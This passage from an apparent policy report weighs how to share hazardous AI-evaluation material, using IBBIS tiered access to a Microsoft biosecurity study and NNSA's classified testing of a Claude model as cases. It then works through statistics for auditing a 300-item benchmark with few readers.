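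According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers began the project in late 2023 and spent 10 months working in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others to find the weaknesses and repair the software. They borrowed the approach from computer security, where people who find a flaw often keep it quiet until the manufacturer has a fix. A public preprint followed in December 2024, according to Microsoft, and the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

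The researchers also consulted government agencies and biosecurity specialists about what to publish. Some wanted complete openness so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others urged restraint. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who contributed to the study, may have had this consultation in mind when he told a National Academies workshop about the outsized influence of cautious reviewers.

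They chose a scheme run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit. It sorts the data and code into several tiers by potential hazard. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, the middle tiers contain sensitive technical data, and the top tier contains the software that would be most useful to an attacker. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she intends to do. If a committee of biosecurity experts approves her request, she signs an agreement tailored to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

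The scheme also allows IBBIS to lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and administration permanently. An access scheme that depends on a three-year grant could leave hazardous files with nobody responsible for them when the grant ends.

*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Despite *Nature*'s refusal in 2012, at least one prominent journal will publish a paper when some of the supporting material is available only on application.

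### How far the IBBIS scheme has proved itself

Microsoft's account dates from the scheme's launch, so it describes the rules but not any results. Without the number of applications, approvals and refusals, and the time each decision took, outsiders can't tell whether a qualified critic would wait a week or a year for the data.

The scheme has been used a second time. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, withholds its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directs requests to IBBIS. But this does not show that outsiders can build on the original work. All 12 contributors to the first study listed by Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* are among the follow-up's 13 authors, and they did not need to apply for their own data.

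One of the study's contributors, Tessa Alexanian, works for IBBIS. Someone who suspects a mistake in the study therefore has to request the evidence from an organisation that employs one of its authors and receives money from the company that led it. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated a critic unfairly, and an endowment is safer than an annual payment, which a displeased sponsor could stop. Still, IBBIS could remove much of the doubt by keeping the study's authors out of decisions on requests and by publishing how many requests it refuses and, in general terms, why.

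An AI evaluator who copied the IBBIS scheme would have to change how readers receive the material. Approved users sign an agreement and then receive the data, so the scheme is closer to a licensed download than to a data enclave. Once the files are on a university's computers, IBBIS has to rely on the agreement and the university's security. An enclave would protect the protein sequences better, and remote execution would let a researcher test the most hazardous software without receiving a copy.

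The hazard in the Microsoft study was also unusual because software updates could reduce it. Many DNA suppliers installed better software before the researchers described the weakness. Each update made the weakness less useful to exploit, which could give IBBIS a reason to lift its restrictions. Updates can also reduce the hazard from many elicitation methods, but not from laboratory techniques.

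### Nuclear testing inside the classification system

The United States has restricted access to nuclear weapons knowledge under a separate system since the 1940s. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing or making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, unless the government has declassified it. This applies even if the author has never worked for the government, though the courts have never fully settled how far the government can enforce the rule against private citizens.

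An AI model complicates this because it might produce secret information in answer to a stranger's question. The company's staff could read the answer, but without clearance they would have no authorised way to learn whether it was right. A government expert might disclose a secret by confirming to them that one paragraph was correct.

OpenAI wrote the nuclear tests for its o1 model from unclassified material because it neither had nor sought clearance for restricted nuclear information. In the model's December 2024 system card, the company warned that the law limited how deep and specific such tests could be, and that a comprehensive assessment would need the Department of Energy's involvement.

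In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, so that people with clearance could test one of its Claude models. Axios reported in November that NNSA specialists had been questioning the model in a top-secret environment since April to find out whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information.

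The readers had clearance, so they had already passed background checks and accepted a legal duty of secrecy. The environment kept the questions and answers away from Anthropic's ordinary systems. Many of the people qualified to judge the answers also knew the secrets already, so reading a correct answer taught them little. An enclave could not have supplied that advantage. Few virologists would learn so little from the correct answers to a broad biology test.

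According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, and Anthropic did not publish the results. Anthropic relied on these assessments instead of running its own nuclear evaluations. Outsiders could confirm that the partnership existed and read the company's description of it, but they could not check which questions the specialists asked, how hard they tried to get past the model's refusals, or whether they graded the answers correctly. Anthropic's own engineers could not check most of this either.

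NNSA's verdict is still better than a developer's own assurance. NNSA earns nothing from the release of a new Claude model, and its specialists know far more about nuclear weapons than a software company does. But government testers can make mistakes that the public has no way to detect. A separate team of cleared specialists could repeat part of the test and publish one sentence on whether it reached the same verdict. NNSA could probably also release the number of testers and the hours they spent without helping anyone build a weapon.

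The partnership produced a classifier, which Anthropic developed with NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories and announced in August 2025. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones about subjects such as power stations and medicine. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs to guide it. Anthropic described the list as controlled but not classified, so technical staff without clearance could work with it. The company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

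Here the specialists turned secret knowledge into a tool that others could use without knowing the secrets. An evaluator could do something similar with a hazardous biology test. A small group would read the answers, then write grading software or list warning signs for everyone else. The other users would have to trust the group's judgement. People outside NNSA were in a similar position, because they could not tell from the 96% figure which dangerous conversations the classifier would miss.

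The legal basis for classification would be harder to copy. The executive order that has set the general American rules since 2009 covers information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A biology test written by a non-profit with private money would ordinarily fall outside it. The government could buy the test or commission its own, but classifying it would shut out a large share of the people who could find its mistakes, because most virologists have no clearance and many of the best are not American.

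### Comparing the access arrangements

| | Readers | Speed | Access from other countries | How secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | Flu researchers and health officials worldwide, had the scheme existed | No mechanism after about four months | Essential, and the main source of difficulty | The journals published revised papers |
| IBBIS | Applicants whom a committee approves; number not in the published accounts | Nearly two years from the start of the study to the launch | An international non-profit decides; the published rules mention no nationality test | IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk subsides |
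| NNSA testing | Cleared specialists with a need to know | Testing within months of the first contacts; a public tool in the second year | Very limited | The Department of Energy can declassify information; there is no fixed date |

The number of readers explains much of the difference. The H5N1 details were useful only if they reached the people watching for the virus. With 10 readers in each of 15 countries, the scheme would have had 150 readers. Using the earlier illustrative risk of one leak per thousand readers, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 14%, compared with 1% for 10 readers. Checking an AI test takes much closer to 10 readers, because the public can benefit from a good check without reading the answers. The failure to find a way to share the H5N1 details is therefore less discouraging for evaluators than it first appears.

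Speed is a bigger worry, because the 18 days SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra would be far too short to set up a committee, negotiate agreements and vet specialists. NNSA could start quickly because it already had cleared staff and rules in place. An evaluator without these would need to approve readers and sign agreements before the developer finishes the model.

Foreign access depends partly on who runs the scheme. In 2012 the board's majority feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect them. A Geneva organisation is less likely to be suspected of this, although one funded by an American company might still be. The United States shares some nuclear weapons information with allies under special agreements, most extensively with Britain since 1958, so British specialists could in principle join a classified test. Most other countries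 would have to take the result on trust, even if their citizens used the same model.

None of the arrangements set a date for ending secrecy. IBBIS comes closest because its rules allow for the risk subsiding, but Microsoft's account does not specify what evidence would be enough or how often anyone has to check. American nuclear secrets can stay secret indefinitely because they are exempt from the automatic declassification that applies to many other old government records. That makes sense for a weapon design that will still work in 50 years, but applying it to a method of getting past one model's refusals would keep critics from examining the method long after the developer had withdrawn the model. A committee that has to justify each renewal of secrecy would be more likely to notice the withdrawal than one that waits for somebody to ask.

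## A worked access plan for a benchmark of 300 questions

A hypothetical benchmark contains 300 questions, 270 marked as ordinary and 30 as hazardous. Ten outside specialists have offered to check it, and the evaluator has to decide how much each of them may read. All figures are illustrative. The example keeps the earlier assumptions that each reader has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, and that anyone who leaks passes on every hazardous question she has read.

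### Three plans

In all three plans, the ten specialists may read the ordinary items. The plans differ in who reads the hazardous ones.

Under Plan A, all ten reviewers read all 30 hazardous items in an enclave. Under Plan B, the evaluator divides the 30 items into five groups of six and assigns two reviewers to each group. Under Plan C, one auditor reads six hazardous items she draws at random, and her programs run on the other 24 without displaying them.

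| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who read hazardous items | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Hazardous items per reader | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Exposures | 300 | 60 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one leak | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of leaked items | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

The last row is the number of exposures times the leak risk per reader, so Plan A's figure is 300 × 0.001.

A leak is as likely under Plan B as under Plan A, because ten people still leave with hazardous knowledge and the leak formula still gives 1.0%. But a leaker under Plan B has only six items to pass on. To lower the chance of a leak, the evaluator has to use fewer people. If two reviewers each read all 30 items, the number of exposures stays at 60 and the chance of a leak falls to 0.2%, but either reviewer could leak the whole set.

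These counts are right only if the items were sorted correctly. Suppose three of the 270 ordinary items are actually hazardous and all ten specialists read them. That adds 30 uncounted exposures. Plan A's total rises by a tenth, from 300 to 330, while Plan C's rises from 6 to 36. An evaluator who chooses Plan C should therefore have someone recheck the ordinary items before the ten specialists read them.

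### What six clean checks can miss

Plan C's auditor reads a fiftieth as much hazardous material as Plan A's reviewers do between them, and she can miss a great deal. If D of N items are flawed and she reads n of them, the probability that she sees no flawed item is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, guidance from an American national laboratory, uses this formula to plan searches for contaminated patches in a building.

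There are 593,775 ways to choose six items from 30. If ten items are flawed, 38,760 of those choices avoid all ten, so she would get a clean result 6.5% of the time. With 11 flawed items, she would get one 4.6% of the time. After six clean checks, she can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than ten of the 30 items, or a third, are flawed.

| Flawed items among the 30 | Chance that six checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
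|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 29 |
| 3 | 49.9% | 19 |
| 5 | 29.8% | 13 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 7 |
| 11 | 4.6% | 6 |

The last column comes from a formula for election audits by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, who wanted officials to be able to use it with a hand-held calculator. To find at least one of b bad items among n with probability c, one checks

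(n − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b))

items, rounded up. With three bad items among 30 and a 95% target, this gives 29 × 0.632, or 18.3, so the auditor needs 19 checks.

When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans nuclear inspections, its experts also calculate the chance of finding at least one defective item in a range of scenarios, from a few gross defects to many small ones (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*). An evaluator should likewise report several rows of the table instead of only the most flattering one.

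Ten flawed items out of 30 is plausible, since some well-known benchmarks are about that bad. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review that found errors in 68 of 200 random tasks (34%) from BIRD, a test of turning plain questions into database queries. BIRD's team later revised the benchmark after a manual review but left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged, which is a good reason to use outside checkers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a lower rate for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test. The reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely. Neither test is about weapons, and their error rates may not carry over to a biology test that specialists wrote and checked with more care.

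The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every flaw she reads, an assumption PNNL states. Plant health inspectors allow for mistakes, since the international sampling standard described by NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, includes "efficacy of detection" among its parameters. If Plan C's auditor notices only 70% of the flaws she reads, and ten of the 30 items are flawed, she will find no flaws in her six checks 18% of the time.

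*Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* notes that auditors often enlarge a sample as a safety factor, and that clients often object to the cost. When the items are hazardous, a larger sample also means more exposures.

### How many items to read, and who picks them

Six items is a small sample by ordinary auditing standards. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general of the US housing department, asks for at least 90% confidence and tolerates an error rate of 5% to 10%. To meet the loosest version of that standard, the auditor would have to read 16 of the 30 items without finding a flaw. Those 16 exposures would give 0.016 expected leaked items, still about a quarter of Plan B's figure.

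She could even read all 30, which would halve Plan B's exposures and keep the chance of a leak at 0.1%. But the evaluator would then have no second opinion on any item, and one person would know the whole set.

Whatever the number, the developer should not choose the items. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* provides an official precedent. A country under inspection may limit inspectors to a certain number or percentage of its buildings, but the inspectors pick which ones. In exceptional cases, the country may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. The inspection team must be as small as the task allows, and inspectors are to begin with the least intrusive methods wherever possible. If the country withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern some other way.

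The parallel is imperfect because the convention allows these measures to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but in Plan C the 24 unread items are part of what the auditor is checking. The developer should therefore have a stronger duty to offer other evidence, which could include the specialists' separate votes on each answer and the results of the auditor's own programs.

The evaluator should finalize the answer key and publish a hash of it before the auditor draws her sample. Otherwise, somebody could quietly correct the six items she picked and leave the other 24 unchanged.

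A purely random draw might also miss an entire subject. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark that addressed this problem. Reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels, taking some from every category and extra from the suspicious ones. They found two errors, a raw rate of 2.2%, but the estimate fell to 0.85% once the researchers adjusted for the oversampling. The researchers warn that categories with no observed errors may still contain some. With six items, the auditor could take one from each of Plan B's five groups and a sixth from the group that worries her most, but the simple formula above would then no longer be exact.

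The CyberGym reviewers also worked without seeing the original labels. Plan C's auditor could answer each item herself before she opens the key. An answer she reached independently is better evidence than her agreement with one she has just read.

### Reading more when something looks wrong

A clean sample and a bad one call for different responses. Aslam and colleagues expect a single bad precinct to trigger a wider investigation of an election. ISO (2017) has a two-stage rule for batches of goods that is easy to adapt:

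- If none of the six items is flawed, the auditor stops.
- If exactly one is flawed, she draws six more and stops only if all of those are sound.
- If two or more are flawed, or the second sample contains a flaw, the evaluator moves to Plan B.

This rule would wrongly leave the evaluator with Plan C about 7.5% of the time if ten items were flawed, and about 72% of the time if three were. It would therefore usually detect a test with many flawed items but miss one with only a few.

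Programs can suggest further items to read. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, which combines AI reviewers with fixed rules to look for defects in a benchmark's specification without running the test on a model. Its confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, and an expert still has to judge each finding. If a tool like this flagged four of the 24 unread items, an expert's review of those items would raise Plan C's exposures from 6 to 10.

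Checking the grading also adds to the auditor's exposure. NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators compare an automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample and read transcripts for unexpected behaviour. If the auditor reads ten replies to each of her six items, she reads 60 more texts, any of which could be more dangerous than the item it answers. Plan C's figure of six exposures covers only the check of the items and their answers.

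### When the ranking changes

If every reader has the same leak risk, then whatever that risk is, Plan A leaks 50 times as many items as Plan C on average, and Plan B leaks ten times as many as Plan C. At a risk of one in a hundred, the expected number of leaked items is 3 for Plan A, 0.6 for Plan B and 0.06 for Plan C. At one in 100,000, the numbers are so small that an evaluator might reasonably care more about wrong answers.

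That comparison requires judging how bad a leak is relative to a mistake. Suppose ten items are flawed and each reader independently notices 70% of the flaws in what she reads. On average, Plan A's reviewers would find nearly all ten, Plan B's would find 9.1, and Plan C's auditor would find 1.4.

Plan B therefore finds 7.7 more flaws than Plan C and adds 0.054 expected leaked items, so it is preferable to Plan C if a leaked item is less than about 140 times as bad as a missed flaw. Plan A finds only 0.9 more flaws than Plan B and adds 0.24 expected leaked items, so it is preferable to Plan B only if a leaked item is less than about four times as bad as a missed flaw.

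| Leak risk per reader | Plan A is best if one leaked item is as bad as | Plan B is best at | Plan C is best at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 38 missed flaws | 38 to 1,400 | More than 1,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 4 | 4 to 140 | More than 140 |
| 1 in 100 | Fewer than 0.4 | 0.4 to 14 | More than 14 |

Nobody can say precisely how many missed flaws would be as bad as one leak, and a missed flaw could be serious if it helped a dangerous model pass. But it is hard to believe that leaking a hazardous item is only four times as bad as missing a wrong answer, so Plan A looks like a poor choice unless the leak risk is very low. The table also overstates Plan A's benefit, because real reviewers often overlook the same subtle mistake, which means the eighth or ninth reader adds even less than the table shows. Plan C's benefit is understated, since an evaluator who found one or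 two flaws would read more.

Each person's risk of leaking may also differ between plans. One auditor with a risk of one in a hundred under Plan C would create about the same chance of a leak, and the same expected number of leaked items, as ten reviewers who each have a risk of one in a thousand under Plan B. Plan C depends heavily on vetting one person well.

Suppose one of the 30 items carries nearly all the danger and nobody knows which. All ten reviewers read it under Plan A, two read it under Plan B, and Plan C's auditor has a one-in-five chance of drawing it. The chance that it leaks is 1.0% under Plan A, 0.2% under Plan B and 0.02% under Plan C, so the plans rank in the same order as before. The IAEA has a comparable problem, because its sampling plans assume that every item in a group holds the same amount of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s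 inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary.

If the evaluator does know which item it is, she could give it to one specialist who already knows the answer, which adds a single exposure. She should also exclude it from the auditor's draw and say so in the report.

The ranking changes most if the items are useful to an attacker only when most of them are together. A single leaker then does no serious harm under either Plan B or Plan C. At least five of Plan B's reviewers would have to pool what they remember to reassemble the set. Plan B is therefore nearly as safe as Plan C, and its reviewers check every item.

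### Which plan suits which purpose

Plan C suits an outsider who only has to confirm a developer's claim, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as one of the purposes of outside assessment. The plan is enough to confirm a score, and its sample makes it unlikely that more than a third of the answer key is wrong. One auditor might also finish the job in the few weeks before a model's release, but she could not honestly certify the whole test.

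Plan B is the better way to supply expertise that the developer lacks, because someone has to read every item to find most of the mistakes. A new benchmark needs this full review before anyone relies on it, and so does an old one that has failed Plan C. Pairs of reviewers will sometimes disagree, and if a third specialist settles five disputed items, the exposures rise from 60 to 65.

Plan A is defensible when all the readers already know the material, as with government nuclear specialists. It could also suit a study of how much experts disagree, though harmless items would usually be enough for that.

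An evaluator can use Plan B once to validate the items, then Plan C at every model release. Over 18 releases, with new readers each time, this would come to 168 exposures, compared with 1,080 if the evaluator used Plan B at every release. After a substantial change to the items, the evaluator would need to use Plan B again.

### What the public should learn

The public report can describe the check in some detail without describing the items. For Plan C, it should disclose:

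- that 30 of the 300 items were restricted, that one auditor read six of them, and how she drew them;
- the number of flaws she found and how far they changed the score;
- how many flawed items a clean result could have missed;
- the score on the 30 hazardous items separately from the score on the other 270;
- what score would have counted as evidence of danger, and whether the evaluator set that threshold before the test;
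- any disagreement over what the results mean;
- whether anyone removed passages, who asked for it, and whether the removal affects the conclusion.

The separate score is important because the 24 unread items make up only 8% of the test. If all 24 answers were wrong, the overall score could change by at most eight percentage points, while the score on the hazardous items could change by up to 80. The score on the hazardous items is probably the one that matters for a safety decision.

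McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to explain how they selected a subset of items, state their thresholds and report notable disagreements. SecureBio says in its reports whether redactions materially affect the conclusions, and it publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest publishing a summarised or redacted version of an audit and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. That works for trade secrets, but if the full version reproduced the auditor's six items, giving it to 12 board members would create 72 exposures, more than the whole of Plan B. The board needs to know how bad the problem is but seldom needs to see the items, so its version should leave out hazardous detail too.

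### Who reviews the results, and when restrictions end

Under Plan B, the other reviewer in a pair can check a draft for hazardous statements without a new exposure. Under Plan C, nobody outside the evaluator's team except the auditor has read the six items. An outside specialist who read all six would double the exposures to 12. To add fewer exposures, one of the item writers could mark passages as hazardous, and the specialist could open an item only if the auditor disputes the mark.

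The readers' access should end first, within days. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends access to sensitive technical material for a fixed period and at a limited rate. It cites Apollo Research's rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. Each reader has only six items, so a rate limit would add little protection and the fixed period matters more.

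The audit's conclusion should also state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings. In this example, the verdict would lapse if the answer key or automated grader changed, and any conclusion about the model itself would lapse when a new version replaced it.

The items can stay secret longer, but the evaluator should review their secrecy at least once a year, and sooner if a countermeasure appears or someone else publishes the same information.

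### A checklist for judging an access plan

SecureBio puts canary strings in its tests. These are unique sequences of characters that reveal a copy if they appear elsewhere. It also searches for tasks that have leaked publicly. Neither method would detect someone misusing what they remember from a test, so a lack of warning signs is only weak evidence that an access plan is working.

| Question to ask before anyone reads | Sign that the plan is failing |
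|---|---|
| Which claim will the readers check, and what would refute it? | They finish without a verdict on the claim |
| Does the exposure count include sorters, graders and people who review the results? | The item log passes the planned total |
| Who picks the sample, and is the answer key already fixed? | The key's hash changes after the draw |
| How many flawed items could a clean check miss? | Someone later finds several errors in a test that passed |
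| Can a reader ask for more items, and who decides? | Programs flag items that nobody has permission to open |
| What could the worst single leaker give away? | A canary string or an item's text appears outside |
| Can the developer remove criticism that reveals nothing dangerous? | Most redactions concern unfavourable findings |
| Will independent specialists accept the terms? | Known critics decline, or the model is on sale before they finish |
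| Who must justify each restriction, and by what date? | Restrictions continue with no recorded reason |
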